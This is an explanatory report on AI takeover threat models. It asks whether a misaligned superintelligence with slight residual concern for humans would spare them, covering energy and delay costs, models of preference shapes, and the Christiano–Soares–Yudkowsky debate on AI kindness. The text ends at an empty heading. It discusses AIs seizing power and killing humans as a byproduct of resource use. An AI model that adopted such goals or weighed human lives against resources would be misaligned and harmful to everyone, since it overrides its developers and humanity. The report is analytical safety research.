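# Would a small concern for humans in a misaligned AI last, and would it keep anyone alive after a takeover?

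## What is the question, and why would an AI that did not care at all kill everyone?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against the wishes of their developers and of humans generally. Some researchers who take the possibility seriously expect that every human would then die. Others think many people might live, because an AI with other main aims could still care slightly about humans, and keeping them alive might take almost none of its resources. They disagree about whether that slight concern would exist at all and, if it did, whether it would last and help anyone.

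Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described takeover in a 2026 lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He said that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have no more effect than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines takeover more precisely. It excludes cases where AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, as well as worlds in which digital successors of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

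An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Greenblatt reserves the word for egregious cases in which no other group of humans controls the AI either, so a model that thieves stole and used for themselves would not qualify. Great intelligence does not prevent misalignment. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that the central difficulty is that being intelligent is very different from wanting what humans want (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

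Philosophers distinguish between valuing something instrumentally, as a means to something else, and valuing it terminally, for its own sake. A nineteenth-century carter valued his horse instrumentally, as transport, while someone who keeps a horse today because she likes having it around values it terminally, at least in part. In this report, residual concern means a weak preference for human survival or welfare in an AI that mainly wants other things. Such concern matters because humans would probably have little instrumental value to an AI that had already taken over.

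### The argument from indifference

The standard argument for expecting extinction comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on the web forum LessWrong, he asked what an AI would do if it did not care at all about humans or any other sentient life. He assumed that the AI is a superintelligence, meaning far more capable than any human, and that more resources would help it achieve its goals, but he did not assume that it is hostile.

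Such an AI could put the matter and stored energy in human bodies and the rest of the biosphere to other uses. Soares recalled, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes. On this view, speed has lasting value because faster probes would reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach.

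Soares argued that an indifferent AI would not need to choose between mining asteroids and harvesting Earth, even though Earth holds only a tiny fraction of the universe's energy. It would harvest the biosphere too if doing so yielded more energy than it used. The AI could also kill people without touching them, because Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun in energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) or took the Sun apart.

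Christiano replied under the post that the byproducts of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate, and he thought this more mundane danger was both more likely and more important than the Dyson sphere. Greenblatt also treats industrial expansion as the main way an uncaring AI would end human life, perhaps by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere for material. This version of the argument is the hardest to rebut. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that any technology could ever take living things apart for their atoms as efficiently as the argument seems to need, but industry could overheat the planet without such technology.

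Soares had a separate reason to expect an AI to kill humans. A species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thought killing humans would be easier than running a surveillance system they couldn't subvert. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That seems right, but an indifferent AI would still have a reason to kill everyone, because it would then not have to spend any energy on guards.

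Being useful to an AI would not protect people for long either. Humans keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something better than a cow. Soares argued that an AI able to rearrange a person's atoms into a better worker or trading partner would prefer to do that. The number of horses fell steeply once cars arrived, and the horses that remain do so because some people enjoy having them.

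Let *c* be what the AI would lose, measured by its own goals, by sparing humans, and let *v* be the value it places on their survival for any reason. It spares them only if *v* is greater than *c*. For a wholly indifferent AI with no outside incentive, *v* is zero, so it would not spare them if *c* were even slightly positive. This is why Soares could treat the smallness of Earth as irrelevant, while Christiano could regard it as decisive, because a tiny *c* may be easy to exceed once *v* is above zero.

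Two objections concern the assumptions about the AI itself. Soares wrote throughout of "the AI", but a commenter thought a single system was unlikely to end up in charge. Others answered that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. One of them pointed to the colonial powers, whose constant wars with each other did not save the peoples they conquered. The second objection is that an AI might not want to grow fast. Greenblatt grants this but thinks it changes little, because if several AIs hold power, one that does want growth would pursue it unless the others stopped it, and even slow-growing AIs might kill people as a side effect of their other activities.

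There is little dispute about the indifferent case. Greenblatt, who thinks extinction unlikely overall, accepts that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had neither a motive of their own nor an outside incentive to keep humans alive. Christiano called death through sheer indifference possible, but less likely than death through other causes such as war between AIs. Soares added a sentence to the top of his post restricting it to a truly indifferent AI, and acknowledged in the comments that the argument shows that everyone will probably die only if one also assumes that the AI will not care. He believes it will not, because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that holds up under reflection and at the limit of capability, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. The remaining dispute is about an AI that cares slightly or has some outside reason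 to spare people.

### What counts as survival

Loose vocabulary has made the dispute look both larger and smaller than it is. One reader of Soares's post confessed to no longer knowing whether "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of AI catastrophe, meant the chance of unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes generally. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply the word "omnicidal" to scenarios where all or almost all humans are killed, which puts extinction and the survival of a remnant under one name. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, a forecasting exercise on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates extinction from "existential risk", a wider term that takes in permanent disempowerment as well. Four outcomes need to be kept apart:

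- Extinction. In Greenblatt's definition, every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover, and the takeover is the cause.
- Survival of a small population, for instance in a sealed shelter while industry makes the rest of the planet uninhabitable.
- Survival of most people without power. Earth stays livable and most lives go on, but humans no longer decide what happens to the world.
- Survival only as uploads. An upload is a running digital copy of a person's brain; the AI scans people and keeps the copies, and their bodies perish.

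According to Greenblatt, preserving Earth would take more of an AI's resources than keeping human bodies alive, which would take more than keeping people as uploads. An AI with very little concern for humans might therefore keep them only as uploads.

People also disagree about which of these outcomes count as survival. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person consented or would accept it on reflection, but he does if the person would reject it. He also counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, turns them into extremely different people, such as by rewiring their brains to approve of it. Soares is stricter in one respect. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but if that AI built an improved facsimile of humanity, he would still say it had killed us. The two camps therefore disagree partly,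 but not mainly, about what counts as survival.

In the same thread, a critic argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so predicting near-certain death would mislead them if survival without power were a serious possibility. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system at a low level of technology, but he thought that outcome improbable. Greenblatt thinks that whether extinction after takeover is 10% or 90% likely should not much alter what anyone does, since humans lose control of the future in either case.

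### How the debate developed

In 2022 Soares argued against the hope that a superintelligence would leave humans a share of the universe as part of a tacit bargain. He wrote that an AI gives something up only when it expects to get more of what it wants by doing so. In 2023 he published his post on indifference and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which disputes the idea that concern for other beings arises in any intelligent mind without special effort. Christiano replied at length to both 2023 posts. He mainly argued that humans care a little about the preferences of agents too weak to affect them, and that an AI might do the same.

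The argument revived in September 2024, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that being able to give something away easily is not a reason to do it, just as a billionaire's fortune does not lead him to send small sums to strangers. MIRI (2024) posted the essay on its blog on 23 September. By the end of the month, David Matolcsi had replied with a different argument, that an AI unsure whether it was living in a simulation might spare humans as a precaution.

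By 2025 both sides had stated their positions in general terms. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI introduction to the subject that Soares and Yudkowsky co-wrote, stated that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared the following month. Greenblatt published an estimate the same year in which he expected a great many deaths but probably not extinction.

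Takeover has come to look much less remote, even to people who were once fairly hopeful. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) said Christiano had long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and be made safe. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano added that most people could die, and that the figures were his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

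Two months later he spoke more strongly. He gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026), and opened the first evening by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Wells also reports him saying that many people would be reasonably likely to die during the transition, or soon afterwards if nobody kept the environment habitable, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they lived. A few days later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). The coin flip and the earlier 15% are not directly comparable, because the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down. All these figures estimate the chance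 of a takeover, not how many people would survive one.

### The conditions for survival

For residual concern to keep people alive, several things would have to be true together:

1. Sparing humans costs the AI so little that a weak preference can outweigh the cost.
2. The AI has such a preference when it takes over.
3. The preference is reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would keep it if it could examine and rewrite its own values.
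4. Competition does not wear the preference away by favouring AIs that spend nothing on humans.
5. The preference is for actual people, living in a way they would accept, and not for some altered substitute.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since an AI that cared a good deal about humans would probably meet several of them at once.

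An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them for an outside reason. A distant civilisation might offer it something in exchange for their survival, or the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers reward mercy. Such a reason would have to outweigh whatever the AI gave up by sparing people, and to keep them alive in a form they would recognise as survival. People would also have to live through the takeover itself, whatever the AI's motive. Greenblatt expects very small amounts of concern to help little there, because an AI that could improve its chances of winning by killing large numbers of people would need a much stronger reason not to.

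## How much concern would be enough to keep humans alive?

We can estimate what an AI would lose by sparing humans more easily than how much it would care about them. The loss depends on what it preserves (the whole planet, human bodies in shelters, or digital copies) and on how many other resources it has at the time.

### Sunlight and energy

An AI that enclosed the Sun in energy collectors would give up about one part in two billion of its power by leaving Earth in daylight. Earth catches the sunlight that crosses a disc of its own radius *r*, about 6,400 kilometres, while the Sun's whole output crosses a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres. The disc's area divided by the sphere's is *r*²/(4*d*²), or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Measured power gives the same fraction, since Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun emits.

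To lose so little light, the AI would have to keep a gap in the collectors moving round with Earth. A simpler design would leave a permanent empty ring in the plane of Earth's orbit. The ring would have to be as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, which is 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians, so it would cover about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. It would lose roughly 100,000 times as much light as the moving gap, because light would escape towards every point on Earth's orbit instead of only towards Earth.

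This arithmetic is exact only if the Sun is a point. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, so collectors as close to it as Mercury would need a much wider gap to let all of Earth's sunlight through. A gap that moves with Earth would then lose about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, and a fixed ring would lose a little under 1%. An AI could avoid most of that loss by closing the gap and using mirrors to send Earth its share of the light.

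People need far less energy than the sunlight that falls on their planet. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky put the power used by a human body at 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. This is a minimum, since it excludes the energy lost in growing food and the power needed for air, heat and light. A realistic figure would still be a tiny share of the Sun's output. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimated that humanity controls about 12,000 gigawatts, which is fifteen times the minimum but only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that output.

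Letting Earth keep its sunlight would barely delay even an AI in a hurry to colonise space. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin colonising the entire reachable universe with small self-copying probes. Collecting that much energy without taking Earth's share would take about ten microseconds longer.

### The cost of delay

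For an AI that plans to spread across the galaxies, the main drawback of keeping humans alive is the delay. Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people physically alive would slow industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding regardless of conditions outside.

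Preserving the planet would probably take longer, because industry on Earth gives off heat. Earth's temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the power it radiates, so extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by about 7°C. Industry would reach the 1% level, roughly a hundred times the power humans use today, after about seven doublings, and the 10% level after about ten. An AI that wanted a livable Earth would have to do most of its industrial growth off the planet.

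Lost time reduces the number of galaxies that can ever be reached, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything travelling at the speed of light. Ord calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, holds about 20 billion galaxies, and loses about one light year of radius every year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost in a year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord gives it as one part in 5 billion, or three whole galaxies a year.

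At that rate, an AI that waits a month loses about one part in 60 billion, and it would have to wait five years to lose a billionth. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. He suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth. But a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, in which the AI would have to finish scanning everyone its industry was about to kill. Uploading people instead of sheltering them may therefore save less than his figures imply.

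None of these estimates of what the AI would give up requires an exact figure for the delay. By Ord's estimate, an AI that waited a million years before setting out would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached.

### Why the same sacrifice is large early and tiny later

An AI that has just taken over has little beyond Earth, so sparing the planet would mean giving up most of what it could use. Comparing the power that Earth and human bodies need with Ord's estimates of the power available to larger and larger civilisations shows that the share it would give up falls as its reach grows.

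| What the AI controls | Power (watts) | Earth's sunlight as a share | Human bodies (800 GW) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's human energy supply | 1.2 × 10¹³ | more than the total | 7% |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 100% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

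However, the AI would have to keep humans alive near the top of the table, while it still has few resources. The low estimates still hold because exponential growth turns a large early sacrifice into a short delay. Suppose an AI's industry doubles every year, and the AI gives up half of it at the start for the sake of humans. It then stays one doubling, or one year, behind however large it becomes. Giving up 90% would put it about 3.3 years behind, because it takes 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. On Ord's figures, even that delay would lose it less than a billionth of the galaxies it could eventually reach.

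Sparing humans would require a large sacrifice from an AI that cared about its holdings next year, but almost none if it cared about its holdings in ten billion years.

### How a preference turns into a share

Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms. Ord (2020) argued in *The precipice* that humanity need not rush into space because the relative loss is what matters. Whether an AI would also judge by the relative loss depends on the shape of its preferences, and a simple model shows how much that shape matters.

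Let the AI's total resources be 1, and let *h* be the share it gives to humans. Let *w* be the weight it puts on humans and 1 − *w* the weight on everything else it wants. Both kinds of value are scaled so that *w* = 1/2 means equal concern.

In the linear case, every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last:

*U* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *h*)

Moving one unit to humans gains *w*, the weight the AI puts on them, and loses 1 − *w*. The AI therefore does best by giving humans everything if *w* is above one half and nothing if it is below. A weight of 49% would leave them with nothing, just as a weight of zero would.

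In the logarithmic case, each doubling of resources adds the same value, so the first units matter most:

*U* = *w* ln *h* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *h*)

The AI keeps shifting resources until the last unit is worth the same to it whether it goes to humans or to the AI's other goals. This happens when *w*/*h* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = *w*. A weight of one part in a billion therefore gives humans exactly a billionth of the total, and any positive weight gives them something.

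The remaining case is a saturating concern, meaning a preference that a small, fixed outcome satisfies completely. Say that the AI wants humans to survive, that this costs a share *c* of its resources, and that giving humans more than *c* adds nothing. Its other aims are linear. If it spares humans it gets *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*), and if it doesn't it gets 1 − *w*. Sparing them is better when

*w* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

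For small *c* the right-hand side is almost equal to *c*, so a weight slightly above one part in a billion is enough to justify a sacrifice of one part in a billion.

To compare the three, we can assume that providing shelters would cause a month's delay (about 2 × 10⁻¹¹) and that preserving Earth would cause a year's delay (2 × 10⁻¹⁰).

| Shape of the preference | Weight of 10⁻⁹ on humans | Weight of 10⁻¹⁰ on humans |
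|---|---|---|
| Linear | Humans get nothing | Humans get nothing |
| Logarithmic | Enough to preserve Earth | Enough for shelters, but not for Earth |
| Saturates once people are safe in shelters | People live in shelters | People live in shelters |
| Saturates only if Earth is preserved | Earth is preserved | Earth is not preserved |

The calculation behind the saturating result assumes that the AI values every galaxy equally for its other aims, so the result does not depend on those aims having diminishing returns. Making them logarithmic would hardly change the threshold, since ln(1 − *c*) is very close to −*c* when *c* is small.

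If those other aims could also be fully satisfied with limited resources, the AI would have resources left over, and any positive weight on humans would be enough to keep them alive. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely. He argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred assorted wants, at least one will probably be open-ended, so that more energy always satisfies it a little better, and that one such want is reason enough to enclose the whole Sun. But the same AI could also have an easily satisfied concern for humans, and that concern could still protect them.

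A saturating concern, one that a limited number of humans would satisfy, is a natural way to understand an AI that values a small human population for its own sake. Someone who values her horse for its own sake may refuse to sell it for a modest sum and still not want a thousand more horses. An AI could value humans in much the same way.

How many humans it wanted would then matter a great deal. Suppose the concern were fully satisfied by 100,000 people, whose bodies run on ten megawatts. The AI would pay for those 100,000 and gain nothing by its own lights from one more, so almost everyone else could die while its concern for humanity remained strong enough and entirely sincere. A concern for each living person would protect far more people, but at a higher total price. (The AI might also be satisfied by something other than people as they are now, which is a question about what the concern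 is for, not how strong it is.)

### Caring slightly and giving a slight share

The hopeful argument often relies on the inference that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a slight share of its resources. In the model, this inference is valid for logarithmic preferences but not for linear ones. If the concern saturates, the inference is valid when the weight on the concern exceeds the share of resources needed to satisfy it. A claim that an AI cares "slightly" therefore has to specify how the caring is measured, and two natural units give opposite answers.

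A billionth of the affectable universe is about twenty galaxies. So if an AI gave human survival a weight of one part in a billion, and its other aims were linear in resources, it would value human survival as much as everything it could do with twenty galaxies. That stake is small relative to everything the AI wants, but far larger than anything humans have ever traded.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and values a star at 10 points if humans have it and 1,000 if the AI does. This AI would never give humans a star. But killing everyone would lose it 8 billion points, far more than the solar system is worth to it, so the reader supposed that it would slow its expansion to let people live.

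With Ord's figures, this AI's concern would not be enough. It would value eight billion human lives as much as eight million stars. The affectable universe holds at least 10²¹ stars, and a delay loses more than 6,000 of them every second, so the AI would accept a delay of about twenty minutes to save everyone. To accept a delay of one month, it would have to value each life at more than two stars. An AI could care about every living person, and even give up an entire solar system to save them, but still be unwilling to accept a month's delay.

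Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* made similar points without the numbers. One supposed that an AI would pay a dollar to keep you alive, but argued that in an economy that was taking Earth apart, food and air would no longer be freely available, and the sealed habitat you needed would cost much more than a dollar. The same commenter noted that an AI might prefer a world with more happy humans, all else being equal, but never act on that preference because doing so would always mean giving up something else it wanted.

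Still, an agent need not value humans against galaxies at a fixed rate. Few people would kill everyone on a planet of harmless aliens to gain a galaxy, and most would not change their minds if offered two. They object to the killing, and their objection does not weaken in proportion to the prize. An AI with a weak version of this attitude might give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans, whether that amounted to a power station or twenty galaxies. Greenblatt concludes that extremely small amounts of motivation could suffice, depending on the AI's exact preferences, and this willingness to give up a fixed share is the preference that matters most to that conclusion.

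It would be hard to tell in advance which attitude an AI had. An AI that valued humanity at eight million stars and one that valued it at a billionth of everything would both refuse to kill everyone to gain a factory or a continent. They would act differently only if galaxies were at stake.

### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about whether the AI would have any such preference at all, whatever its shape. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Yudkowsky says Arnault would refuse if you asked him for $77, even though he would never miss it. Random generosity would not help you either, because if Arnault spent $77 on one arbitrary thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible things than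 that.

In a follow-up, Yudkowsky said he had meant the comparison to refute only the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He was not denying that Arnault had ever done any good. Whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. In the model, a small *c* does nothing to make *w* positive. Yudkowsky added that if engineers knew how to make an AI want humans to live, they would not need the solar system to be large, since human bodies run on so little power.

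Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is less than 0.1% of his wealth but more than a million times the fraction that Earth would need. It would therefore have been right to guess that a man that rich would give a little to the less fortunate. Others answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that the stranger asking for $77 is not one of them. An earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as the example and made this point explicitly.

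The charity figures show that someone who cares about many things may readily give up a little for some of them, but they cannot show that an AI would care about humans.

A better objection is that humans would be asking to keep what they already have, rather than asking for a gift. There is also only one Earth to leave alone, whereas giving $77 to every person alive would cost Arnault more than three times his fortune. The number of claimants matters because if granting one claim takes a share *c* of the AI's resources, granting *n* equally good claims takes *nc*. One commenter imagined a future AI refusing to grant humans an Earth because every earlier generation of AI would then want one too. If each claim took a billionth of the AI's resources, a billion of them would use up everything. But humans already exist, and they built the first of those AIs, so it is not obvious that a billion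 others could make an equally good claim.

The objection works only if the AI is somewhat reluctant to take things from others or to harm them, which is again a matter of *w*. An AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would see no difference between taking Earth from humans and declining to give it to them, because the same atoms would be at stake.

Readers also complained that the title suggested a much wider conclusion than the essay supports, since many people who expect AIs to spare humans don't base that expectation on the size of the solar system. The comparison succeeds within its limits, but it doesn't rule out that a small amount of the right kind of concern could be enough.

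### When enough concern still fails

Impatience could make even the right kind of concern useless. The small losses estimated above assume that an AI values a galaxy reached in ten billion years as much as one reached tomorrow. If it discounts the future at a rate *ρ* per year, it loses about *ρt* of the total value by delaying everything for a short time *t*. At 5% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, it loses 0.4% from a month's delay. That is about 250 million times what it would lose in galaxies, and the weight it must place on humans rises by the same factor. To lose less than a billionth of the total from a month's delay, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year.

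Even a patient AI could have reason to hurry. If every month of delay carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything to an accident, the expected loss from a month's delay would be a millionth of everything, which is 60,000 times the loss from the expansion of the universe over that month. Competition could also give an AI reason to hurry, by putting any AI that held back at a disadvantage.

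However, Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI has less to gain from taking over, particularly if much of what it values would have lost its worth by the time it won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with humans now. The AIs that would lose the most by sparing humans are therefore somewhat less likely to be in a position to decide whether to spare them.

An AI might also have a strong enough preference but never act on it. People and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other business. If someone who earns $100,000 a year gives a cause a weight of one part in a billion, the cause deserves a hundredth of a cent a year, which is too little to justify the effort of remembering it.

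Greenblatt suspects that AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed than people to look after such things. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, know that it was, and still do nothing. The scale of the available resources supports his view, because a billionth of the affectable universe would be enough for a great deal of administration.

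But the AI would have to avoid killing humans each time it chose where to mine, where to release heat or what to do with the oceans. If it took humans into account 99.9% of the time, and any one lapse was fatal, they would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand such choices and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. An AI that adopted one standing rule and checked every plan against it could avoid this problem with little effort. It would have to adopt the rule before it did anything fatal, such as boiling the oceans.

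## Would a misaligned AI care about humans at all?

In his 2023 reply to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to helping weaker beings, and he thought nobody had grounds for such confidence. Soares answered that he had not really tried to quantify his view and was not sure he would go above 90%. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

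### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether the weak agents who happen to exist get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense wants the actual cows to get what they want, and tries not to do anything to them that they would find perverse if they understood it. Someone who only liked the look of cows might be happier with well-made cow-shaped objects. Christiano measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. If the agent's mind works like an economy of competing parts, the measure is the share of those parts that are kind.

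By this measure humans are somewhat kind. Christiano thought it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents, with only a small part of that going to cows. Anyone who is sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which is a million times smaller, has to explain why it would differ so much from the only intelligent minds we have been able to observe.

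He added that varied preferences give kindness more chances to appear. If an AI's motives consisted of a trillion independent parts, and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, at least one would be kind about 63% of the time. This depends heavily on the parts being independent, because if training made either all of them kind or none, the chance would be one in a trillion. The kind part would also need some way to claim its share, for instance by bargaining with the others, because in an AI with a single linear preference the other parts would always outweigh it.

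Training would be unlikely to remove such a small motive, since an agent that gave away a trillionth of its resources would do almost as well at any task as one that gave away nothing. Christiano concluded that whether an AI cares about humans depends on quirks in how its particular mind forms. He also saw reasons why AI training might produce kindness. Developers train models to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and then reward the models for being helpful and for seeming kind. He thought humans had faced, if anything, stronger pressures to be unkind than AIs do. He gave little weight to the fact that nobody knows how to align an AI deliberately, because humans evolved kindness without anyone designing them to be kind.

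A single case can be strong evidence, which weakens the obvious complaint that he generalised from one. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance that only one mind in a million is kind, and a 1% chance that half of all minds are. A mind picked at random is 500,000 times more likely to be kind in the second scenario, so after meeting one kind mind picked this way, this person should be more than 99.9% sure that half of all minds are kind.

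Humans are not a random sample, however, and critics compared Christiano to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Any species might assume that its own quirks are widespread. Christiano accepted that this would be a fair criticism of someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do, since humans ask about art only because they happen to like it. But the question of whether a powerful AI would kill the species that built it was not chosen to fit the human answer, because any such species would want to know, including one with no kindness at all.

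Soares restated the argument as saying that the chance of an AI caring about humans starts at about 50%, and that evidence about the peculiarities of human development might lower it to 10% but not to 0.1%. He wrote that the exchange had changed his mind somewhat. He now thought there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI with more or less random drives would keep existing humans around, though he expected it to warp them into something it preferred. His main remaining doubt was about the form the caring would take.

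### The evolutionary reply

The sharpshooter exchange leaves a gap in the argument from the single example of humans. Humans are evidence about evolved minds, but they are evidence about AIs only to the extent that similar processes shape both. Yudkowsky's argument depends on those processes being different.

In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, so they relied partly on general goodwill. The people around them were usually allies, which made indiscriminate niceness fairly safe. Humans also use empathy to predict what other people will do, and they acquired religion and a belief in objective morality for reasons particular to humans. Evolution had little time to act on them after they became clever enough to work out when kindness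 benefited them. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky gave evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs trained by current methods about zero.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers reward AIs for behaving kindly, but he expects the rewards to make AIs want proxies for kindness. Evolution favoured humans who ate energy-rich food and had children. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat and a desire for sex, and once they had the technology they made ice cream and condoms. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pleasing people might come to want some pattern of words or sign of approval that accompanied pleased people during training. With enough power, it could produce as much of this as it liked without any people.

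Christiano found the list of accidents unpersuasive because Yudkowsky had not shown that human circumstances were unusually favourable to kindness. An alien species would have its own list of such accidents. If ten independent factors each add a little kindness, the total also varies less between species, relative to its average, than if one factor produced all the kindness. With factors of equal size, the relative spread is about a third as large.

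The reply works if each factor adds to kindness on its own, but not if kindness needs all of them at once. Ten independent conditions that each hold half the time all hold in only about one case in a thousand. People with no religion and no belief in objective morality often care about animals, so at least those two conditions don't seem necessary. But we can't test whether empathy is necessary, because we can't rerun human evolution without it.

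Christiano also pointed out that human kindness had survived a complete change of environment. People descended from small bands of hunter-gatherers now give money to strangers on other continents and protect species they will never see. If the accidents on Yudkowsky's list produced a motive that lasted this well, he saw no reason to assume that the stronger pressures in AI training would produce only the equivalent of ice cream, rather than a proxy for kindness that is itself kind.

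One part of the evolutionary reply persuaded Christiano. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes intelligent. An intelligent AI can work out when to act kindly and do so to serve some other goal, so training no longer needs to give it a kind motive. Christiano agreed that enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it. But if kindness doesn't affect the reward, training puts no pressure on the AI to gain or lose it. One commenter had come to put the chance that aliens would be kind above Yudkowsky's 5%, but still thought AIs would not be kind, because he expected them to become able to take over before anyone had made them value kindness.

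### Farm animals and vanished species

Another objection is that even if humans are kind at the level of one part in a million, that isn't reassuring. Humans may spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend far more on producing meat, milk and eggs. An AI that treated humans as humans treat chickens would be a disaster, even if it also spent some of its resources on human welfare.

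Christiano partly anticipated this. He wrote that we kill cows because killing them meaningfully helps us achieve something else, and that we would not do it for an arbitrarily small reason. In the terms of the earlier model, someone who wants to eat a chicken faces a large *c*, because sparing the bird means going without the meal. An AI with no particular use for human bodies would face a tiny *c*. The farm comparison applies only if the AI wants something from living humans and getting it harms them.

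Wild animals are a better comparison. People have driven many species they rather liked to extinction because they wanted to use the land for something else, and an AI's industrial expansion might do much the same to humans. But preserving a habitat often takes a noticeable share of what a farmer or a country owns, whereas an AI with access to the galaxies would give up less than a billionth of its resources to spare humans.

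Another difficulty is that humans vary widely in how much they care about others. One participant in the debate pointed out that humanity produced both St Francis, who preached to animals, and Spinoza, whom he cited as denying that animal suffering could matter. People are often kind only within their own group, and many ordinary people have gone along with the murder of outsiders. An AI that learned from human examples could end up anywhere in this range. Humanity's average level of kindness hides the people who would give nothing, because others make up for them, but if copies of a single model took over, there might be no others to compensate for its lack of kindness.

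### Two ways for alignment to fail

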